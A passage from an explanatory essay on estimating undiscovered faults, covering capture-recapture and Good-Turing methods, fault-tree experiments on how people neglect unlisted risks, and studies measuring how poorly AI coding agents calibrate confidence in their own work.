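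Volunteers tidying the Riemann hypothesis proof ran into a similar problem. Their rule was that they could delete a statement if no other file used it. Takamatsu and colleagues found 454,574 such statements, but 96.5% of them were used within their own file. The rule could not detect these uses, which could be found only by looking inside the files, so Takamatsu and colleagues conclude that "no reweighting of the observed counts can recover the missing uses".

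AI reviewers can have gaps of this kind. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compares language models with Snyk's code scanner, using the scanner's findings as the reference. Claude Opus 4.6 reported all of the reference findings for SQL injection and cross-site scripting but none of those for insecure transport or type validation. Some of the scanner's findings may not matter in practice, and Snyk has an interest in showing that its product adds something. But if a model never reports a class of fault, comparing two of its runs can't reveal how many such faults exist.

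A different kind of evidence can help. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used capture-recapture to estimate how many actions of AI agents were missing from every log. In the main test, two kinds of log lost records when the components that carried them crashed. A third source recorded the final state of the system, including what the agents had changed or sent out. The 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 usable runs with all three sources, but in only 10 without the final state. The shop has a similar source in its warehouse, because the number of items on the shelf doesn't depend on what the reviewers thought to test.

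Theodoro also found that the method can fail without any warning in its output. In a simulation, the logs lost records 20% more often for actions that the final state couldn't show. The share of intervals containing the true number fell from about 95% to 19%, but the intervals barely widened. Only someone who knew how the logs worked could have seen the problem.

### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

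If the shop's reviewers again find 10 and 8 defects but have 7 in common, they have found 11 between them, and the formula gives a total of 80/7, or about 11.4. The estimate of unseen defects falls from 6 to less than one. The same counts could arise because the reviewers found nearly everything or because they learned from the same textbook and overlooked the same defects.

Reviewers who specialise cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. If one looks only for security holes and the other only for wrong prices, only one defect might appear on both lists, and the formula would give a total of 80.

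It is easy to have a second language model review the code, but its errors may resemble the first model's. Human programmers also make similar errors. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same program separately, then ran the programs on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases far more often than if their failures had been independent.

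*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by coding agents. Two or more programs failed on 429 test cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The programs were written in different languages by models from different companies, but many of the shared failures were traced to the same difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

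Having three programs vote on each answer still cut the average number of failures per million cases from 387 to 131. Voting works better when errors are independent, but it can help as long as the programs don't all fail together. Capture-recapture depends much more on independence, so a second reviewer may catch defects even if the overlap between the two reviewers' findings gives a badly wrong estimate of how many remain.

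The most direct evidence on bug-finding comes from Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*. They had ten models search 20 open-source projects as they stood in January 2025, and compared the findings with 2,457 bugs that the projects' maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. The best run found 20.8% of those bugs. Most of the models' other findings were also real bugs, but the maintainers had not fixed them.

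The agents' findings overlapped with one another much more than with the maintainers' list. Within a typical type of bug, repeated runs of GPT-5.6 Luna overlapped with each other 6.3 times as much as with that list. Other models tended to find and miss the same bugs as Luna. They found 87% of the maintainers' bugs that all nine Luna runs had found, but only 5% of those that none of the nine had found.

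These results show how much a capture-recapture estimate can depend on the choice of reviewers. A Luna run produced about 2,800 findings, and another run repeated 57% of them on average. Treating the two runs as two reviewers gives an estimate of about 4,900 bugs. Luna found 7.6% of the maintainers' bugs, so treating Luna and the maintainers as the two reviewers gives more than 36,000. The first estimate is probably too low because the runs were so alike, and the second may be too high because agents and maintainers find different kinds of bug. Somebody with only the two Luna runs might conclude from their large overlap that the search was more than half finished.

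The agents did find some race conditions. Missing synchronisation and similar faults made up 1.0% of their findings and 1.4% of the maintainers' fixes. The gap was larger for bugs that appear only in a specific environment, which made up 4.7% of the agents' findings and 10.8% of the maintainers' fixes. The agents mostly read code, while maintainers also get reports from people who run it.

An agent may also stop looking too soon. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) reports that when a file contained nine vulnerabilities, models typically found only three or four. Capture-recapture can correct for this if the models stop at different points. If two reviews each find three of the nine vulnerabilities and have one in common, the formula correctly estimates 3 × 3 / 1 = 9. If both find the same three obvious ones, it estimates only 3 × 3 / 3 = 3.

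Shared errors also appear outside programming. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

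Better models may not make estimates of undiscovered defects more reliable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among models that were individually accurate, and among those that shared a developer or a base architecture. A team that picks the two strongest models from one company may therefore get a poor estimate of the defects both missed, even if each model is a good reviewer.

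### The chance that the next failure is new

The shop may have a long record of past failures instead of several reviewers. Suppose it has recorded 200 failures in agent-written code and sorted them by type, and six are of types that appear only once. The chance that the next failure will be of a type not yet recorded is then about 6/200, or 3%.

This is the Good-Turing estimate, which grew out of Alan Turing's codebreaking work at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. His colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The method compares each of the 200 failures in the record with the other 199 and counts it as new if none of them shares its type. Six failures meet that test, so about 3% of future failures should also be of a new type.

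The 3% applies only to failures, so if 5% of the agent's functions fail, the chance that the next function fails in a new way is about 0.15%. The estimate also doesn't measure how many unseen types there are. One type might account for 3% of failures, or 300 types might account for 0.01% each.

Two hundred failures is also a small sample. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee that holds however common or rare the types are. With probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate from N samples is wrong by no more than

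1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / N)

With 200 failures and 95% certainty, the guarantee allows an error of up to 36 percentage points, so it is nearly useless. The limit falls to half a point with a million samples. The estimate is usually much more accurate than this worst case, but the shop should read its 3% as "probably small".

Fuzzers test a program by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs, and they can easily supply a million samples. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) treats fuzzing like a biologist's search for new species. The tester chooses what counts as a species, such as the parts of the program that an input reaches. The Good-Turing method then estimates the chance that the next input will do something no earlier input did.

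*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that when a fuzzer has found no errors, the estimate is still useful as an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes one. An input that triggers the first error would belong to a new species, so the chance of an error can't be higher than the chance of a new species. If 50 species have each appeared once in ten million inputs, the bound is about 5 in a million.

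Unlike the two-reviewer formula, the Good-Turing estimate allows some types to be much rarer than others. It can also be useful when there is no sensible total to estimate. Paina and colleagues showed that their agents' findings fitted a model with a stable core of bugs that most runs report and an endless supply of rare ones.

The estimate assumes that the next sample comes from the same source as the earlier ones. With a fuzzer, the estimate covers only the inputs this fuzzer generates, so if it sends only one purchase at a time, the estimate can fall to zero while the race condition remains.

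The estimate also depends on how people sort failures into types. If the warehouse files its first double sale under "stock miscount", a new kind of fault is recorded as a familiar one. A developer who sorts more finely will have more types with a single failure, and therefore a higher estimate.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts the method to machine-learning systems in use. It counts situations that a system has encountered fewer than a chosen number of times, including never, because one or two examples may not be enough for reliable performance.

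### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Sometimes there is only one analysis of one piece of work. Suppose the agent studies the stock function carefully and reports a 1% risk of failure. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is really the risk if the argument behind it is sound. The argument may rest on a wrong theory, a model that leaves something out, or a mistake in the calculation. The overall risk has to include that possibility:

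P(failure) = P(failure | sound) × P(sound) + P(failure | flawed) × P(flawed)

If there is a 10% chance that the analysis is flawed, and a 50% risk of failure in that case, the result is

0.01 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.059

The risk is 5.9%, almost six times the reported figure. Most of it comes from the second term. If more work of the same kind lowered the agent's 1% to zero, the overall risk would still be 5%. Halving the chance of a flawed analysis instead would lower the overall risk to about 3.5%.

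The correction matters most for very small probabilities. Ord and colleagues use the Large Hadron Collider as their test case, because some people feared that it might destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. If the safety argument had a one-in-a-million chance of being flawed, and a flaw meant a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the overall probability would be about 10⁻¹², which is still tiny but 10²⁸ times as large as 10⁻⁴⁰. The example shows that nobody can be confident of a number like 10⁻⁴⁰ without being almost impossibly sure of the argument behind it. Its inputs are invented, so it isn't evidence that the collider was dangerous.

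The shop can estimate its 10% and 50% from the agent's track record. Suppose the agent reported a 1% risk for each of 1,000 earlier functions. Later checks found that its analysis was flawed for 100 of them, and 50 of those 100 functions failed. Of the 900 with a sound analysis, 9 failed. That makes 59 failures in 1,000, or 5.9%. With a record this long, the shop could simply count the failures. Separating out the flawed analyses is more useful when failures are too rare to count but mistakes in the reasoning are not, as with the collider.

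A second analysis can help if its flaws are independent of the first one's. If each has a 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1%. If one sound analysis is enough, the overall risk then falls from 5.9% to about 1.5%. It stays at 5.9% if the second analysis comes from a model that always makes the same mistakes as the first.

The correction requires a record of similar work, though nobody has to know what the flaw is. The agent's past functions may have run in shops with a few customers an hour, where forgetting about simultaneous purchases rarely mattered. If the new shop sells concert tickets, the same oversight could cause a failure within minutes, and the old 50% would be far too low. Somebody has to notice that the difference in traffic matters, which is hard for anyone who hasn't thought of simultaneous purchases.

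A track record also omits the failures that nobody noticed. Unless the shop audits a random sample of the functions that seemed to work, functions with latent defects count as successes. If the warehouse writes off a double sale as a miscount, the faulty stock function goes into the record as sound code, and the agent's next 1% estimate looks more believable than it should.

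## How people judge risks left off the list

A shop with no track record and no second reviewer can only guess how much risk to set aside for unlisted faults. Psychologists have studied this kind of guess since the 1970s, using word puzzles, general knowledge questions and problems about cars that won't start. Participants often knew that something was missing, but they greatly underestimated how much.

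### A car that won't start

A fault tree is a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes. Engineers rely on them when a technology is too new to have much of an accident record, as nuclear power was in the 1970s. Somebody has to decide which branches to draw, and *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people notice when some are missing.

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a study in which college students considered cars that fail to start and delay a trip by at least a minute. One group of 93 saw a tree diagram with six branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine, and mischief such as vandalism. The instructions warned that these branches probably didn't cover every possibility, so the diagram also had a category called "all other problems". The students estimated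 how many of every 100 starting failures belonged in each of the seven categories.

Another group of 29 saw a pruned tree, without the branches for starting, ignition and mischief. Leaving a branch off a diagram doesn't repair any starter motors, so the failures that the first group put under those three headings should have moved to "all other problems". That category should have risen from 7.8% to 46.8%. It only about doubled, to 14.0%:

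| Cause | Full tree | Pruned tree | Consistent answer for the pruned tree | Answer if the missing causes never occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | 26.4% | 43.2% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | 19.3% | 31.6% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | 7.6% | 12.4% |
| Starting system | 19.5% | not shown | | |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | not shown | | |
| Mischief | 5.1% | not shown | | |
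| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 12.8% |

The last column shows the estimates from the full tree with the three missing causes deleted and the rest scaled up to 100%. The students' answers are very close to these figures. Although they were told in the instructions that the list was probably incomplete, they answered almost as if starters and ignitions never failed.

A third group of 26 students saw the opposite half of the tree, without the battery, the fuel system or the engine. They should have given "all other problems" 61.1%, but they gave it 22.7%. Scaling alone would have produced 16.7%, so they made only a small allowance for the missing causes.

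These figures measure consistency between groups, not accuracy, because nobody compared the estimates with repair records. The students who saw the full tree may have been wrong about how often starters fail. But the three groups were answering questions about the same cars, so their answers should have agreed.

A second study repeated the result. It also found that showing people a pruned tree, which listed fewer causes, led them to give a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start.

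### Fifteen years in a garage

The researchers repeated the experiment with professional car mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. The 13 mechanics who saw the full tree put 6.0% of failures under "all other problems". The 16 who saw the tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches put 21.5% there, but they would have needed to put 44.1% there to be consistent with the first group's estimates. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people.

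That seems a little harsh. If the mechanics had ignored the missing branches, scaling would have given them 9.7%, so they closed about a third of the gap between ignoring the omissions and allowing for them fully. The students with the same tree closed almost none of it. With so few mechanics, the difference might be chance, but the later *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) also found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, though they too failed to adjust completely.

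The mechanics replaced starters for a living, and the page had a category for whatever the tree left out, but they still gave that category less than half the probability it should have had.

### Why "all other problems" gets so little

The low figures could be more reasonable than they look. Readers of a fault tree might assume that a competent person drew it and included every common cause, which would justify a small "other" category. They might also be unsure where a cause belongs. A student who sees no branch for the starting system could file a worn starter motor under "battery", which would reasonably increase the battery's share.

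Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested both of these ideas and a third, availability, the tendency to judge something as common when examples come easily to mind. They varied how credible the story behind the tree was, and separately observed which causes people came up with and how they sorted causes into categories. People had clear expectations of what a credible tree looks like, but credibility explained none of the underestimation. Uncertainty about categories made the problem worse wherever the tree's designers couldn't remove that uncertainty. Availability was the broadest threat to people's estimates.

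Availability distorts other judgments of risk too. In studies that Slovic and colleagues describe, people judged homicide to be about as common a cause of death as stroke, although stroke killed about 11 times as many Americans. Two newspapers the researchers examined ran about three times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from disease. When people read a fault tree, the word "battery" reminds them of flat batteries, but "all other problems" doesn't remind them of any particular fault.

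Asking people to think of examples for themselves can backfire. In one experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who had to produce more reasons for a failure gave a smaller share to "all other problems" than people who had to produce fewer. Producing many reasons was harder, and they seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that there weren't many other problems. In further experiments, people with little knowledge of the subject relied on how easily reasons came to mind, while people with more knowledge relied on the reasons themselves. If the shop's owner, who isn't a programmer, tries to think of ten more things that could go wrong in the checkout and gets stuck after four, the owner may end up more confident than before.

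### Adding branches to the tree

Giving people a longer list avoids that difficulty. In the first experiment, the students with the pruned tree gave 14.0% to everything that wasn't on it. The students whose tree listed starting, ignition and mischief gave those three causes a total of 39%. Adding "two customers buy at once" to a list of possible faults could have a similar effect on readers.

The layout of a list can change people's estimates even when the evidence stays the same. Fischhoff and colleagues found that a cause seemed more important when they presented it as two separate branches, though adding detail within the branches had only small effects. Slovic and colleagues warn that merely discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more probable. Their example is recombinant DNA research, where leading scientists publicly raised some remote risks of contamination and soon regretted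 it because people debating the risks forgot that they were hypothetical. A list can therefore make people worry too much about the risks it includes, as well as too little about those it omits.

A list also leaves out any risk its writers don't know about. Slovic and colleagues give several cases in which experts missed a branch. The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the cables for several safety systems ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems, which were supposed to be independent.

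Experience doesn't always reveal the risks missing from a list. The geographer Robert Kates, who studied people living on flood plains in the early 1960s, found that the worst recent flood tended to set an upper limit on the losses they worried about. He blamed an inability to picture floods that had never occurred. *Out of sight but still in mind*, a paper on risk assessment, argues that assessors should therefore consider what they don't know as an explicit, formal step, using structured exercises of the imagination. Without such a step, assessors can carefully grade the strength of what they know and still overlook what is missing from it.

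### The words that players missed

In the fault-tree experiments, somebody else had removed the branches. In experiments published in 2005, Deanna Caputo and David Dunning studied omissions that people make themselves. *The Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Dunning, 2011) describes the main experiment, which used Boggle, a game in which players look for English words in a grid of 16 letters. The participants spent three minutes on each of three puzzles and then rated their performance and their ability. Some participants got puzzles with many more possible words than others did, so the number of words they missed also varied.

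On average, the players thought they had missed 18 words, but they had missed 154. Players who had missed more words did not give higher estimates. The correlation between the estimate and the true number was slightly negative and not statistically significant.

Caputo and Dunning then gave the players the full list of solutions and asked them to rate themselves again. The researchers calculated how much weight each player's rating gave to the words found and the words missed:

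| Weight in players' ratings of their own ability | Before seeing the solutions | After seeing the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Words found | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Words missed | 0.00 | −0.29 |

Before Boggle players saw the solutions, the words they had missed did not affect how they rated their ability. Afterwards, players who had missed more words rated themselves lower. In a follow-up study, people bet less money on beating another student at the game after seeing the words they had missed.

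The team found the same thing in other tasks. In *You can't be blamed for the unknown unknowns*, Jarrett (2005) lists two of them: finding an artist's name hidden in his paintings and spotting grammatical errors in a text. In both, people judged themselves more accurately after learning what they had missed. Dunning describes another task, closer to code review, in which graduate students in psychology looked for flaws in the methods of four studies. The researchers had planted more flaws in some versions than in others, but the number students missed did not affect how well they thought they had done. When they learned of the missed flaws, they lowered their ratings of their own skill at research methods, except for the skills they used in their own research.

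A second look at the work doesn't necessarily help. In a study by Watts, Rush and Wright that Dunning cites, first-year nursing students were filmed dressing a wound and then watched the whole video alongside an instructor. On average, the students noticed about three mistakes that could have contaminated the wound, while the instructors noticed more than six. Of the errors the instructors saw, the students caught 92% of those involving gloves, but only 24% of those involving cleaning solution and 15% of those involving swabs.

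Each of these tasks had an answer key or an expert to supply the missing items. Caputo and Dunning argue that real problems are often worse, because nobody can list every good solution to a task such as designing an important building, so nobody can tell architects how many they missed. They end their paper by conceding that there were bound to be improvements to it that they had failed to identify.

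### Asking people what they don't know

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called the general pattern "what you see is all there is". People form a judgment from the information in front of them and pay too little attention to what is missing. Walters and colleagues suspected that this causes much overconfidence, and ran three studies to test the idea.

The first study was observational and did not test a remedy. The researchers gave 134 students at the University of Colorado ten general knowledge questions, each with two possible answers, and asked how confident they were in each choice. For three of the questions, the students also wrote down every reason that made them more or less confident. Later they rated each reason on a scale from 1 (completely known) to 7 (completely unknown).

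On those three questions, the students were 67.4% confident on average and right 62.2% of the time, so they were overconfident by about 5 points. Overconfidence was nearly 4 points lower for each step up the scale rating how much a student's reasons dealt with unknowns. Two coders also rated how far each student's reasons favoured the chosen answer. That rating alone explained only about 2% of the differences in confidence, and adding the rating for unknowns raised this to 15%. But students who already felt unsure may have written more about unknowns, in which case the unknowns did not cause the doubt.

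The second study tested the cause directly. Walters and colleagues gave 254 participants at the University of California, Los Angeles, eight harder questions, each with four possible answers. One group only answered the questions. Another also wrote down two pieces of missing information that would help them choose. Asked which of four cars had the largest engine, for example, they might write that they didn't know what a Mazda CX-5 was. The third group used an older technique, writing two reasons for an answer they had rejected.

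| Group | Average confidence | Correct answers | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 61.1% | 37.6% | 23.5 points |
| Listed two unknowns | 56.8% | 41.3% | 15.5 points |
| Argued for another answer | 61.4% | 44.2% | 17.2 points |

Listing unknowns cut overconfidence by a third, but people who did so were still overconfident by more than 15 points. Slightly more than half of the reduction came from lower confidence and the rest from a higher rate of correct answers, which may be due to chance. People who argued for another answer were just as confident as those with no prompt, but they were right more often, probably because some of them corrected a mistake while arguing.

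The third study used easier questions and an older group. Walters and colleagues recruited 270 people through an online panel and analysed the answers of 250. To avoid picking trick questions, they drew 45 at random from a pool of 778,169, covering nine subjects. Each person answered ten questions without a prompt and then ten with one. Among those who listed unknowns, confidence fell from 67.8% to 62.8% while accuracy barely changed, so overconfidence fell from 5.5 points to 0.8. Among those who argued for the other answer, overconfidence fell only from 4.5 points to 3.4.

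Listing unknowns reduced overconfidence from 15.3 points to 6.8 in the four subjects where people were normally overconfident, such as the calories in food. It made almost no difference in the other five, where people were already well calibrated or too cautious. If it had simply made people more pessimistic, their confidence would have fallen in all nine.

The evidence for this is only suggestive. The difference between the two sets of subjects fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.063), and the advantage over arguing for another answer was not significant in this study. The prompted questions always came second, so tiredness or practice could have contributed. Overconfidence here is a difference between two averages, so these results don't show whether the prompt helps people tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

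### Why the prompt has a limited reach

The prompt works by making people search their own knowledge for gaps, so it can find only retrievable unknowns, the ones a person would recognise as missing. Dunning's sample Boggle grid contains 15 words, including "ink", "knife", "kop" and "nim". A player who overlooked "ink" could find it by looking again, but one who doesn't know the word "nim" would never count it as missed, however long they looked.

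A quiz question also makes the search easier than it would be in most work. A question about four cars names all four, so people can go through the names and notice which ones they don't recognize. But nothing in the stock function's code refers to a second customer, so a person reading it has to think of one unprompted.

People do recognise their ignorance when a subject is completely strange to them. Dunning points out that very few people would volunteer to perform a friend's heart bypass, but many football fans think they could manage the team. He suggests that people overclaim when they know just enough to put together a plausible answer. The prompt is therefore least reliable for someone who knows a fair amount about the work but lacks one important fact, because they can easily list two unknowns and feel they have finished. A programmer might write "I don't know how long the receipts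 can get" and "I don't know which currencies the shop accepts", which are both true but unrelated to the race.

### From people to coding agents

These participants were all people, so a coding agent may not set aside 14% where it should set aside 47%, as they did. People's estimates of unlisted risks depend on what they remember, and a model retrieves information differently. Even if its training data covered every textbook fault, the model may, like the mechanics, make too little use of that information.

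An agent that writes its own list of risks may also face a harder task than the mechanics did. The mechanics knew about starter motors, even though their diagram left them out. The risks missing from the agent's list are ones that didn't occur to it, and it has no fuller list to check against.

The results on listing unknowns justify trying the same prompt on agents, but they don't show that it would work. A model can produce two plausible unknowns whenever it is asked, yet its confidence might not change, or might fall equally on every task because the question implies that something is wrong. To find out, researchers would need to prompt an agent on some tasks and not on others, and see whether the prompt lowers its confidence more on faulty code than on sound code. They have already run related tests, in which they ask coding agents to look for bugs before estimating their success.

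The experiments are more informative about the people who read an agent's report. Suppose the shop's agent reports on ordinary sales, bad input and payment failures, and adds that other faults are possible. The owner then has three named causes and a line for everything else, much like the 29 students. Those students also had a warning that their list was probably incomplete, but they behaved almost as if it were complete.

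## How well AI agents judge their own work

In the quiz experiments by Walters and colleagues, people without a prompt were overconfident by 5 to 24 points. Coding agents in early 2026 were overconfident by 34 to 55 points. Researchers have measured this overconfidence many times but know much less about its cause, especially how much of it comes from risks the agent never considered.

### One hundred coding tasks

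Kaddour and colleagues randomly selected 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to existing software. The average task requires changing about 107 lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks. A task counted as solved if the new code passed the benchmark's tests.

Separate agents, built on the same model as the one doing the work, estimated its chance of success, so the estimates aren't strictly self-assessments. One agent read the task and the existing code before any work began. Others looked at the work when it was a quarter, half and three quarters done. Another read the finished patch (the proposed code change). All could read files and search the project's history, but they couldn't run anything.

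| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

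Gemini predicted 77% success for its finished patches and achieved 22%. Its estimates before starting work averaged 99%, so they were of little use for ranking tasks by likelihood of success. Across all models and methods, the errors were mostly overestimates. Of the estimates for failed tasks, 62% were 70% or higher, while 11% of the estimates for solved tasks were below 30%.

The estimates were also poor at separating good patches from bad ones. GPT's estimates after the work had an AUROC of 0.58, with a 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.70, so they could be useless or moderately good as a signal. Gemini solved only 22 tasks, too few to learn much about how it rates its successes.

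In all three models, estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than estimates made afterwards. None of the differences is statistically significant, but the direction is surprising because the later reviewer could also see the patch. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch anchors the reviewer, who then judges how the code looks instead of considering how hard the task is.

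One example is a change to qutebrowser, a web browser, that had to support a new dark-mode setting. Before the work, the agent gave a 45% chance of success and named the biggest risk, which was getting the exact name of an internal setting right without an outside reference. The agent that read the finished patch found the logic sound and gave 82%, but the patch failed. The model could evidently think of the risk when it had no patch to look at.

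### Doubt in the middle of a task

Confidence usually fell as the agents worked. Between the first checkpoint and the last, Claude's average estimated chance of success dropped from 58% to 17%, which is 10 points below its actual success rate. GPT's dropped from 67% to 47%.

Claude's confidence estimates fell by 46 points on tasks it went on to solve and by 38 points on tasks it went on to fail. At the last checkpoint, the estimates had an AUROC of 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. Stopping work whenever Claude's confidence fell sharply would have been about as likely to discard a good patch as a bad one.

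### Telling the reviewer to find bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also tried instructing the reviewer to find problems in the patch, such as edge cases and gaps, before estimating the probability that it was correct. The standard prompt asked only for the probability.

One task was to fix OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue that was not showing a certain identifier. The patch added the identifier to a list of fields to fetch. The standard reviewer saw a small change that matched how the code treated other identifiers, and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer read further and found that the function that assembles the response left out the new field, so the identifier would never reach the user. It gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed.

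The standard reviewer could have opened the same function. The model was easily able to understand the fault, so for the standard reviewer the fault looks like a retrievable unknown. A general instruction to look for problems was enough to find it.

One good case doesn't show that the prompt works in general. It might simply lower every estimate, which would improve calibration without showing which patches are faulty. To find out, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the prompt lowered the estimates for patches that worked and for patches that failed:

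| Model | Average drop on working patches | Average drop on failed patches | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.09 |

The prompt lowered GPT's confidence by about the same amount on all patches, so it didn't help distinguish correct patches from incorrect ones. It lowered Gemini's and Claude's confidence more on incorrect patches, and their AUROCs rose. A real search for faults should produce this pattern, but neither increase is statistically significant, so the evidence is promising but weak.

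Bug-finding reviewers also took 23.4 steps on average, compared with 12.7 for standard reviewers, and cost more than twice as much. Some of the prompt's benefit may therefore come from reading more code.

In 87% of cases, all three models made the same prediction before the work about whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed in 44% of cases, and 38% of the shared predictions were right. A second opinion from another company's model therefore added little under the ordinary prompt, as expected of models that tend to make the same errors.

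Recalibration doesn't supply the missing information either. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), the recalibrated estimates were at most 1% or 2% better than using the average pass rate for every task.

### Predictions made in advance

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before trying them. Every model was overconfident, but most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at picking out those tasks. The Claude family was an exception, becoming less overconfident and apparently better at picking them out as the models improved.

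In a second experiment, each model received nine work contracts in turn and could accept or decline each one. Solving a task earned a dollar and failing cost a dollar. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve about half of them, and each model could see how its earlier contracts had turned out. All the models still predicted success more than half the time, even after a string of failures. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half the contracts, and its profits rose, but it had become more cautious about everything and got no better at picking the contracts it could fulfil.

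This failure has little to do with any particular overlooked risk. A model that has just failed four of eight tasks has good evidence that it misses things, and it could lower its estimate of success without identifying them.

In the third experiment, ten models worked through 499 longer tasks from SWE-bench Verified and gave a new estimate after every action. Most models' estimates did not improve as they learned more about each task, though Barkan and colleagues had expected them to. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence first rose quickly on tasks they would solve, which improved discrimination, and then rose slowly on tasks they would fail, which undid the gain. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

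Kaddour and colleagues found that agents' confidence fell during the work, while Barkan and colleagues found that Claude's rose. The wording of the prompts may explain some of the difference. Kaddour's agents judged a record of partial work and were told to consider whether it showed signs of confusion. In Barkan's experiment, the working agent rated its own chances of success.

### Newer models, and one that underrates itself

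*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) mainly studies whether agents can keep track of time, but it includes a preliminary study in which agents scored their own work. The agents had to rebuild a program from scratch, with only its documentation and a working copy to experiment on. They then guessed their score from 0 to 100, and hidden tests determined the actual score.

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by 20 points on average, and their guesses had little to do with how well each program turned out. GPT-5.6 Sol also guessed too high, including several guesses in the mid-90s for programs that passed fewer than half the tests. Opus 5, by contrast, usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. It guessed 86% for two programs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%.

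Despite its modest estimates elsewhere, Opus 5 overestimated its score on its worst failure, an attempt to rebuild the PHP programming language. Both Opus 5 and Sol could tell that their work on this task had gone badly, but each guessed a score of about 70%. The real scores were 7% and 14.5%.

An agent can underestimate its work on average and still be unable to tell which parts are faulty. If it gave each of 100 functions an 86% chance of working and 97 worked, it would underestimate its success rate by 11 points, but its estimates would not identify the three faulty functions.

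Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, found similarly mixed results in a test on documents. On a short chart-reading quiz, Claude Fable 5 was right 97.1% of the time with an average confidence of 89.3, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 84.3% of the time with an average confidence of 97.8. On harder questions, which required searching a folder of financial documents, models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong.

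Discrimination is sometimes stronger. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models that controlled robots and judged their own progress. The AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.93, depending on the model and the kind of judgment. It was lower when models judged whether the latest step had changed anything than when they judged how far the task had progressed.

### How often agents ask what they might be missing

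The bug-finding prompt tells an agent to look for problems. *Measuring one way AIs lack self-awareness*, by FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, examines how often agents do so without being told to when they forecast events such as whether Congress will pass a budget bill. FutureSearch had a model read the written reasoning behind forecasts on 1,367 questions and rank ten habits of good forecasters by how prominent they were in each forecast's reasoning.

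Three of these habits concern what the forecaster might have missed. The first is the pre-mortem, in which the forecaster imagines that the forecast has failed and asks why. The others are considering how someone with different assumptions would read the evidence, and looking for wildcards, events outside any trend. The measure was how often each habit ranked among the three most prominent, and FutureSearch added the figures together:

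| Agent | Pre-mortem | Other perspectives | Wildcards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch's own agent | 37.8% | 20.3% | 2.9% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.5% | 5.1% | 0.7% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.8% | 1.6% | 0.3% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.3% | 1.7% | 0.7% | 7% |

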